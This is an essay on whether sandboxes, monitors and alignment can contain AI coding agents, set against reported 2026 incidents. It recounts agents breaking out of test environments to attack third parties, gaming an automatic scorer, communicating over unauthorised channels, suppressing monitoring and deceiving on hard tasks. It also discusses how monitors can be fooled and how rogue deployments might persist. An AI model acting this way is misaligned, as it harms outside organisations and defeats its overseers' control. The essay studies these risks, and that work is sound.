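The argument is strongest for the AI coders used inside AI companies. They write most of the companies' new code, help with the research behind the next model, and sometimes work on the software that restrains them, as when Claude translated the program that Claude Code runs on. Taken together, this work is not a narrow task, even if each request is small.

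### What its supporters want instead

Many who accept the argument would solve alignment first. If a system reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, a flaw in the sandbox matters much less. Bostrom argued in 2014 that people would have to master motivation selection unless they meant to keep a superintelligence confined forever. He thought they would have to do so early, because a system that was already superintelligent might resist having its goals changed. But nobody can yet guarantee alignment, which is why companies turned to containment.

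A second proposal is to build capable systems that don't pursue goals at all. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, and several colleagues described such a system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) and called it Scientist AI. It has two parts:

- a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data it has observed and estimates how likely each theory is;
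- an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions and gives the answers as probabilities.

Neither part is supposed to have goals or choose actions in the world. Bengio hopes scientists could use the system to speed up research, and companies could use it as a guard on ordinary AI agents. If the hospital's AI coder proposed restarting the invoice program, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the restart would cause serious harm, and the hospital would block it if the estimate was above some limit.

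A Scientist AI would avoid the trade-off in using a weak model as a checker. It could be as capable as the system it checks, and people would trust it because it has no goals. Using it this way would still be a form of containment.

The plan has at least two problems. First, developers have made much of their recent progress in coding by training models to complete tasks, and it is unclear whether a system trained only to explain and predict could keep up. Second, a system that answers questions can easily become part of one that acts. Bostrom noted that people could ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions, or even for the source code of a system that carries out commands. An AI coder's scaffold already turns text into action in a similar way. Somebody would have to stop people from doing the same with a Scientist AI, and Vinge's point about competition suggests that people would want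 to do it.

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to halt the race to superintelligence by international agreement, with strict monitoring of the computing power needed to train advanced AI. They consider both alignment and containment far too immature to rely on. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues more mildly that people should work hard to be able to slow or steer AI development when safety requires it. The essay acknowledges that restraint might give an advantage to authoritarian governments, that a badly run attempt might cause a backlash without making anyone safer, and that progress could build up during a pause and then arrive all at once. But it argues that "even limited or temporary success" could make a significant difference.

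A halt would also not remove the AI coders that companies already use. The hospital would still need permissions and a sandbox for those.

### The reply that containment buys time

The best reply to this argument accepts most of it but holds that containment only has to work for the next few generations of models, not against a superintelligence forever. A company could treat those models as possibly disloyal and still have them work on alignment, better monitoring and ways to understand what goes on inside a network. If the work succeeds, the company can rely on alignment by the time its models are too capable to contain. Redwood Research, which has done much of the work on AI control, designs its methods for these intermediate models and doesn't expect them to contain vastly superhuman ones.

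As early as 2014, *Superintelligence 13* compared capability control to slowing down AI research, since both help in the short term "while we find better solutions". Its notes add that a controlled AI might be almost as useful as a friendly one, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation. They also mention a scheme by the researcher Paul Christiano for getting an openly hostile AI to help with some kinds of problems.

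This reply changes the question from whether containment will eventually fail to whether it will last long enough, which depends partly on whether people can check the system's work. Bostrom suggested that when answers take a lot of work to check, people could check a random few and, if those are all correct, trust most of the rest. But he warned that this can't make people confident in answers they can't check at all. A deceptive system could answer honestly whenever it expected that people could check, and mislead them the rest of the time.

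People can check some safety research fairly directly, such as a faster monitor or a proof about a sandbox. They can't easily check a claim that some training method will keep a much more capable future model honest, because that model doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the claims people most need to check are all of this second type. That seems too strong, since better monitors and sounder sandboxes would extend the period in which containment works. But because claims of the second type are hard to check, a company could do years' worth of useful safety work with contained models and still lack the one result it needed.

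The time might also be short. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow eightfold in a year, so a few generations of models might pass in a year or two. A careful company could lose much of that time to a careless one. The same worry appears in the reading-group notes, that somebody else's unrestricted AI may overtake the contained one. The company also has to use the time for safety work, when it could earn more by having the same models write software for sale.

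### If capability jumps

The whole reply depends on "approximate continuity", an assumption that Shah and his colleagues make explicit in DeepMind's 2025 strategy paper. It means that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps relative to the computing power and research effort that go into them. If so, each model is only somewhat more capable than the last. Developers can then test their safeguards on the current model, leave a safety margin, and expect those safeguards to hold for the next model while they prepare for the one after that.

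The assumption is that capability rises without jumps as research effort increases, but it could still rise quickly in calendar time. If AI takes over much of the research, a company might fit several years' worth of effort into a few months. People could then have too little time to test one set of safeguards before they need another.

If the assumption is false, the trouble starts before the company releases the model. The company would train and test the model behind safeguards designed for a much weaker predecessor. The older models used as trusted checkers might not understand the new model's work, and the predecessor's good record would be weak evidence about the new model. The company might first learn of the jump in capability from a failure, which is the situation Yudkowsky and Soares fear.

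METR's measurements give DeepMind's assumption some support, since the time horizon has risen fairly steadily over many models. But the horizon is an average over many tasks, which can rise smoothly while a single skill improves suddenly. One such skill, finding flaws in the software that confines the model, matters more than most for containment. Anthropic also conceded in August 2026 that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale, and a sudden change in goals would make even a model of ordinary ability much harder to guard.

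A developer that doubts the assumption can train in smaller steps and test the model during training as well as at the end. An easier option for the hospital is to wait a few months before adopting a new model, while others discover any unexpected behavior. The developer's own staff can't wait, since they use the model first.

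## Has isolation held in practice?

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's models got through a barrier meant to contain them. In the other companies' cases, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake.

All the tests measured how well a model can attack computer systems. Developers want to know this before they release a model so they can choose suitable safeguards. They often run such tests with some of the usual safeguards switched off, because they can't measure a model's ability to attack if it refuses to try. The sandbox therefore matters even more in these tests than in ordinary use.

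### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, while taking a test called ExploitGym. Each of the test's 898 tasks requires a model to exploit a software flaw to find a hidden answer. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

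The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. That service had flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand and thought it was sound.

OpenAI reported in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, saw some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of another cloud company. On 19 July they gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products.

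OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. They identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged about 70,000 messages through a channel OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents already had a way to produce answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers as legitimate. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents were worried about, so the attack did not raise their scores.

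OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised channel and reaching the internet. The leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp how much the agents were communicating.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
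- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken over the package service. They took it offline, fixed the flaws they had found and restarted the cybersecurity tests on 7 July.
- On 8 July, agents reached the internet again.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. On 19 July, an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led the company to begin stopping the tests. It didn't connect the intrusion with its own agents until 20 July, and it told the public the next day.

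OpenAI already had automatic monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and on most of its staff's work with AI coders, but it says they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. An alert also doesn't guarantee that staff will stop a test. They traced the alert of 27 June to the right test but let the test continue.

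### The tests that Irregular ran

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July with 141,006 test runs and turned up three incidents the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records the first search had missed. All four happened in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cybersecurity skills for several AI developers.

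Each test placed Claude in a fictional scenario with instructions to break into another machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed.

Meta and Google later confirmed incidents in tests that Irregular had run for them.

| Model | When | What it did outside the test | How it ended |
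|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Broke into third parties' systems | It had tried to abort the task beforehand but could not |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April to July 2026 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records | It continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April to July 2026 | Published a malicious package in PyPI, the public repository for Python software; 15 systems ran it, and Claude used credentials from one to enter a security company's database | PyPI removed the package after about an hour |
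| Anthropic's internal research model | April to July 2026 | Broke into one company's application | It stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta confirmed it on 5 August 2026 | Broke into a company and changed its internal systems | Meta has not said |
| Google's Gemini | May 2026 | Entered three companies' systems | It stopped when it realised that the companies were real |

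Meta blamed the hack on an error by its testing partner that gave the model unintended internet access, according to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026). An unnamed source quoted in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* described changes to internal systems. Meta would not disclose more about what its model did, a reporter said in a radio interview carried by WUWM (2026), so outsiders can't judge how serious the changes were.

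Google confirmed the Gemini case in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Google's Heather Adkins said that the company had made sure the three organisations knew and had worked with its partner on changes to the tests (The Straits Times, *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*, 2026). Gemini reportedly took no information from the systems it entered (Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). Irregular said that the cause was the same issue that had affected the other developers, and that it had told all of them, including Google, in late July. The public learned of the Gemini case about seven weeks later.

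All six isolation failures in the table trace back to one supplier's test environments, so they are not independent. They are strong evidence that some of the world's best-funded AI companies didn't check whether a contractor had closed a connection. We can learn much less from them about how often a properly closed sandbox fails.

Anthropic's explanation also changed. On 30 July it said its incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure because Claude had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims based only on Claude's stated beliefs. By then it had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, editing the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real hardly changed what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

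Anthropic now describes the behaviour as misaligned. It found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on and were willing to cause harm to finish a narrow task. It found no sign that they had goals beyond the task or had tried to hide what they did.

### Whether the cases apply to ordinary coding

Ordinary coding requests, such as a hospital asking for a date filter, don't call for the AI to break into anything. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and the safeguards on its released models would help if it did occur. OpenAI built a new test after the incident and found that its models' tendency to attack computers outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and scaffold from its released products. That figure comes from early experiments and shows how large the drop can be, so ordinary users may not get the full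 reduction.

OpenAI's trouble began during training, not in a cybersecurity test. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet, a task OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible because it depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get internet access and failed. By 26 May, other agents in OpenAI's research environment had succeeded.

Impossible tasks mattered in July too. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

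A hospital could just as easily give its AI coder an impossible task. If the trial database is down, the coder can't run its tests for the date filter. A persistent one may look for another database and, if it runs under a programmer's account, might find the live one.

Trouble with the safeguards also isn't confined to tests. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. This doesn't show that the agents broke out of a sandbox.

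### How often sandboxes hold

No developer appears to have published how often sandboxes hold in everyday coding. A useful estimate would require counts of all sandboxed sessions, those in which the AI coder tried to cross the boundary, and those in which it succeeded.

Anthropic's reviews come closest to measuring how often isolation fails. Six of the 141,006 runs in its first search led to a break-in, or about one in 23,500. But Anthropic didn't report how many of those runs had an open connection, so this figure can't be used as a sandbox's failure rate. If only a few hundred did, the break-in rate among runs where the model could get out would be far higher.

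Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. It found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

*Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately reviewed recent tests in its own sandboxes and found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside systems. Anthropic did find several misconfigurations that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. This is mildly reassuring about the sandboxes themselves, but less so about how people set them up.

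The lack of public reports from ordinary users is weak evidence that isolation has held, because people may not notice when something goes wrong. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it had managed to contact two of the affected organisations, and neither had detected the intrusion. A hospital with two programmers would probably not detect one either.

### Better barriers, more monitoring or more failures

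These incidents lend strong support to the case for better barriers. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the Hugging Face breach more a containment story than an attacker story. He argued that the security basics of the past thirty years still decide the outcome. This is hard to dispute in the Irregular cases, where Claude used basic techniques and had no barrier to defeat. Anthropic believes those incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

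The OpenAI case is harder to reconcile with this view, because that sandbox was closed and OpenAI had tested it. The agents also got back on the internet three days after staff found the earlier breach and began fixing it. Supporters can reply that the design broke Saltzer and Schroeder's rule about shared parts, since many separate runs shared one package service that had internet access. The case is then evidence against this sandbox more than against sandboxes in general. But OpenAI has far more security expertise than most of its customers, and some of them will make the same mistake.

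Barriers also can't help when a test needs the internet. Irregular blames the incidents on human oversight, but argues that nobody can fully test a model's cybersecurity skills without internet access (Johnson, 2026, *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents*). In one of its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions too. The overnight invoice repair has the same difficulty because it needs the live database.

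This is the best argument for monitoring. Tom Kellermann of the security company TrendAI told reporters that "containment and monitoring are no longer optional", according to Defense One (2026). Anthropic had mostly reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the fact. It has since tried out several monitors on its first three incidents:

- New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably.
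- The checks in Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves or blocks actions for the user, would have stopped two of the three.
- New monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, which Anthropic considers the most worrying.

These results support using several different kinds of monitor. They come from incidents that Anthropic already knew about, so the monitors may do worse on new ones.

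People who expect more failures as models improve can cite how quickly OpenAI's agents found another way out. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* objects to dismissing such worries as a belief in "magic". Sceptics used to say that AI would be dangerous only if it could magically get billions of dollars of computing power, and companies then supplied the money by ordinary means.

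The incidents don't show danger rising steadily with ability. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on real systems. Still, 30% is far too high to leave the connection open. Better alignment training may be making models less willing to do harm even as they become more able to, but there are too few cases to tell which change will matter more.

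### What the companies changed

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and stopped using it. It also announced broader changes:

- Risky code from models must run in virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network restrictions.
- OpenAI will use its own models to keep searching its sandboxes for flaws.
- Monitors must read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever it uses tools in training or tests.
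- Training will reward models for stopping safely or asking for help when a task is broken or impossible.

OpenAI also wants to respond faster, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. This could still take an hour, long enough for an agent to issue hundreds of commands. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases, which would remove most of that delay.

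The changes have delayed OpenAI's work. It paused part of the training of its latest models, and at the end of August its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape and ends the task. It admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Outside testers who use its unreleased models with reduced safeguards must now commit to checking before every test that the sandbox is closed, confirming that the task can be solved, and monitoring the model throughout. In the old prompts, the model was told that it had no internet access. Testers should now tell it not to use the internet, an instruction that still applies if somebody has left a connection open.

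### Pressure from outside and California's lawsuit

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta about the risks of using unreleased models internally with reduced safeguards, even for testing.

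California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He argues that the company misled people about its safeguards and that its practices are a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the public. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change those practices, give up any profits from them and pay civil penalties.

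California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed Bonta's investigation and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from that number without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and what counts as losing control.

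OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

The other companies' incidents only partly support Pusateri. Anthropic, Meta and Google had apparently not noticed an open connection at a supplier. OpenAI found on 5 July that its agents had taken over an internal service, and it restarted the tests two days later without the monitors it already used on most of its staff's AI coders.

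## Would an AI coder work against its developers, and would they notice?

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how an automatic scorer worked. Agents that secretly pursue their own aims are a greater danger to a developer. METR investigated this danger at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a few months before the attack.

METR divided the question as a detective might:

- means: which harmful actions the agents could take;
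- motive: whether they might attempt them;
- opportunity: whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

Deliberate harm requires motive, means and opportunity, so a company could argue that its models are safe by showing that any one is missing. For example, a model that can't write a working program lacks the means to sabotage one, whatever its goals. Alignment is meant to remove the motive, and containment the opportunity. But nobody can yet show that a capable model completely lacks any of the three, so in practice the company would have to multiply several fairly small probabilities. Suppose a model has a one in ten chance of having the motive, a one in ten chance of having the means if it has the motive, and a one in ten chance of getting past the safeguards if it tries. The overall chance of deliberate harm is then one in a thousand.

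### Rogue deployments

METR focused on the danger of a rogue deployment, which it defines as "a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". The agents could stay on the company's own computers. At the hospital, for example, the AI coder that repaired the invoice program overnight might leave a copy of itself running on a billing server without anyone knowing.

Most containment applies only to agents that someone knows about. A company sets permissions for the sessions it starts and monitors them. An agent running outside that system could pursue its goals without hurrying. Anthropic's February risk report lists a persistent rogue deployment inside the company as one of eight routes to catastrophe.

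The danger of a rogue deployment depends largely on its robustness, meaning how much effort people need to find it and end it. An engineer clearing old programs off a server might end a fragile one without realising what it was, while a robust one could survive a determined search.

### What METR found at four companies

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed each company's use of AI as a whole from 16 February to 16 March. This suits the question better than testing one model at its release, because staff may have been using the model before then. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. The companies also supplied unpublished information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

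METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assessed the agents' means using six benchmarks, the companies' accounts of how they used agents, and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. One of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, asks an agent to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could do this for programs that would take a person weeks to recreate.

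The agents did well where progress is easy to check, as in MirrorCode. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions. An agent would need these skills to hide from a company searching for it.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

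This conclusion is a judgment about what the agents could have done, and it is hedged with "plausibly". Its reassuring half also assumes that the company investigates. OpenAI responded slowly to its agents in June and July, which suggests that a company may be able to stop its agents and still not do so in time.

### What motivated the agents

METR collected incidents from public documents, companies' private reports and its own tests, and rated each one on two scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended, and deceptiveness measures what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. The hospital's AI coder would be overreaching if it used a programmer's password to open a database it had no permission to use, and it would also be deceptive if it then erased the record of this.

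METR also considered which behaviors the companies' training rewards. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' inclinations or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. This makes its evidence harder to dismiss than the experiments that Pistillo and colleagues cite in their memo to the US government. But incidents that people happened to notice and report are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave.

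METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached, sometimes egregiously, to complete the task or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports similar findings about Claude Mythos Preview, which METR credited with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. Anthropic had seen a willingness to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks, and in rare cases earlier versions of the model had hidden what they did. The company considered this undesirable but did not think it significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

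### Why the motive matters for containment

Agents that cheat to finish a hard job are easier to guard against than agents that want power. They misbehave mostly on difficult or impossible tasks, so staff know where to look. Their cheating is also common enough to show up in a sample. If agents cheat in one hard job out of 20, a reviewer who examines 60 such jobs has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, provided she recognises it. Developers can remove some of the cause by checking that tasks are possible and rewarding agents that stop and ask for help, as OpenAI now plans to do. Such an agent also has little reason to keep misbehaving once the job is finished.

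An agent that wanted long-term power might behave well until what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, so reviewing a sample of its ordinary work might reveal nothing. It would also have a strong reason to attack the safeguards, since everything it did later would be easier without them, and perhaps to help other copies of itself.

The absence of known bids for power is good news, mainly because it suggests that agents are not planning across many tasks. It is less reassuring about how much damage they can do, because the attack on Hugging Face needed no motive beyond a better test score. A monitor can also become a target if it gets in the way of finishing a task. Passwords and computing power are useful for almost any hard job, and a model repeatedly rewarded for grabbing them in training might start doing so by habit. Such a habit is speculative, but the possibility is a reason not to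 treat finishing a task and gaining power as permanently separate motives.

The absence of known bids for power is evidence about the agents' motives, but its strength also depends on how likely the companies' monitoring was to catch one. An outsider might start with a 20% suspicion that some agent at these companies has made a serious attempt. Hearing of none should lower that suspicion to about 2% if the companies would have noticed 90% of attempts, but only to about 15% if they would have noticed 30%.

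### How reliable the monitoring is

METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. In an exercise inside Anthropic, a METR researcher playing a misbehaving model defeated the existing monitors with modest effort.

A model would have found this much harder than the researcher did, because a model has to do most of its difficult planning in text that a monitor can read, while the researcher could plan in private. METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It concluded that disabling or fooling the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

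Much of the monitoring happens after the AI has acted. In February, Anthropic listed automatic review of its staff's Claude Code sessions as "offline" monitoring, alongside checks on pull requests, security monitoring and whatever staff noticed while working. By August it also listed measures that block actions, including sandboxes and classifiers (small models that sort actions into acceptable and unacceptable). Later review may be enough for a small rogue deployment that staff can still shut down.

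Part of Anthropic's argument in August was that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that monitors would cover many of them, and that staff would detect at least one. If the attempts are independent, even a 20% chance of catching each one gives a company an 89% chance of catching at least one in ten. But if all ten exploit the same blind spot, the company may miss every one. The argument is also weak for a model that waits until it is confident and tries only once.

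A developer can look for misconduct, announce what it found and still have missed a serious case. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed the January incident because it relied on an AI agent to find the relevant records, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic found the missing records only when it was assembling material to share with METR. These records came from tests, so the lapse is not a fair measure of how well Anthropic monitors the AI coders its staff use.

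### Why readable reasoning helps

Language models produce text in small pieces, with limited computation for each piece. To work through a long series of steps that each depend on the one before, a model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper for long multiplication. METR concluded from information about how the companies had built their models that none of the most capable ones could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them out.

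METR also tested models on four benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning, and ran experiments on how misleading the written reasoning can be. The companies stated that they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. Such training might lead a model to write a presentable account for the reader while doing its actual reasoning outside the text.

Written reasoning helps containment mainly by giving earlier warning. If a model has to plan in writing, it may reveal a harmful plan before acting on it, whereas a log of commands may look harmless until the harmful one runs. Written reasoning also helps a monitor tell a mistake from a deliberate act. If the hospital's AI coder deletes a failing test, its reasoning may show whether it thought the test was out of date or knew that the filter was broken.

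### Why it may not last

The simplest reason is that models are improving. A stronger model can work out internally what a weaker one has to write down, so a plan that takes a page of reasoning today might need no written reasoning in a few years. Anthropic treats keeping secrets and "opaque reasoning", which doesn't appear in the text, as abilities to assess in each risk update. METR has studied how far models could learn to control what appears in their reasoning. In its 2026 plan, Google DeepMind already expects that reading the reasoning will eventually stop being enough.

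Training can also make the model's written reasoning unreliable. Suppose a grader sees the reasoning and gives a lower score whenever the model writes that it is about to cheat. The model can raise its score by no longer cheating or by no longer mentioning it, and the grader can't easily tell which has happened. This can happen by accident, so the companies' statements about what they did intentionally don't rule it out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists topics from Anthropic's August report, including the exposure of written reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". He also lists an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

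People disagree about how much to expect an AI coder to work against its developers. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say the AI safety community expects alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. They place their own view between that community's and the cybersecurity community's. Whichever view is right, the best available monitoring depends on a property of today's models that developers could lose by accident.

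### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has been publishing its own estimate of the danger since 2025, and the estimate has been rising.

| Date | Models | Anthropic's rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 (pilot) | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
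| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2", an unreleased internal model | Low |

The rating covers only catastrophic harm. In February Anthropic gave priority to cases in which a model's sabotage could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. The risk can therefore be rated "low" even though METR found that agents routinely deceive people on hard tasks.

Anthropic published the August rating on the 14th, but it describes the position on 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. That was before OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and before Anthropic found its own break-ins.

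The first claim in Anthropic's argument is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", roughly the ability to undermine oversight on purpose without getting caught. Much of the rest depends on it, because Anthropic treats the lack of observed sabotage as evidence that there was none. The first limitation the company lists is that covert abilities may be stronger than it believes. Another is that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks.

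Anthropic thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model were broadly misaligned and nobody knew. Its confidence in the "low" rating therefore comes mostly from believing that such a model is very unlikely to exist. The August report includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may well catch errors in the reasoning, but its approval is weak evidence that Claude can be trusted.

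### METR's verdict in October

METR reviewed the August rating in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Its best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

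The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the document, with examples that the company left out of the public one. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly light and based on that document alone, so it is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about the models themselves.

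METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already cited limited capability as part of the reason for thinking that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk. By the following summer, models had improved a great deal, and METR was relying mainly on their limited capability.

Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, which is a general difficulty for all these ratings. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved its behaviour or taught it to game the benchmark. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, so she is describing the limits of her own field. She also considers companies' claims too vague for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly.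 For example, if a rating moves from "very low" to "low", two careful readers could attach quite different probabilities to either phrase.

### What happens when the models improve

The argument that a model is too weak to do harm becomes less convincing as models become more capable. In the example with three chances of one in ten, suppose a new model is as likely as the old one to have a bad motive, but its greater ability raises its chance of having the means to nine in ten and its chance of getting past the safeguards to one in two. The overall chance rises from one in a thousand to 45 in a thousand.

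A developer can offset this only by improving one of the other two factors, and it must also show that it has. For instance, better alignment training might halve the chance of a bad motive, but according to METR's reading of Anthropic's report, the methods for confirming this are not good enough yet.

In May, METR predicted that within months agents would be able to start substantially more robust rogue deployments. If time horizons have kept doubling every four months, the models of early December can handle tasks four to five times as long as the models METR assessed in the winter could.

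Task length is a crude guide, however, because agents were weakest at stealth and strategy. These skills are harder to train than coding because a computer can't score them as easily, so stealth may improve slowly for a while. But if training penalises only the cheating that graders detect, a model can also score higher by getting better at avoiding detection, which would improve its stealth as a by-product.

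The speed of improvement depends partly on how much AI is speeding up AI research, and the evidence on that is also thin. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR and Anthropic's own researchers had that evidence and were still significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

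METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise with the four companies in late 2026. Its autumn reviews of Anthropic's risk report address some of the same questions, but for only one company. A second round would be most useful if it again compared agents' ability to start a rogue deployment with their ability to keep one hidden. In March the agents could plausibly start one but not keep it hidden, and the argument that the risk was low depended heavily on that difference.

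## Who makes sure the restrictions stay in place?

METR's winter assessment covers the safeguards that four companies had at the time. Any of the companies could have loosened its safeguards a week later, and outsiders might never have learned of it. The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its AI coder's access to the live database should expire in the morning, after the invoice repair. But if the invoices fail again two nights later, a tired programmer may make the access permanent. Probably nothing bad will happen that week, so nobody will be prompted to revoke it.

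### Why restrictions loosen

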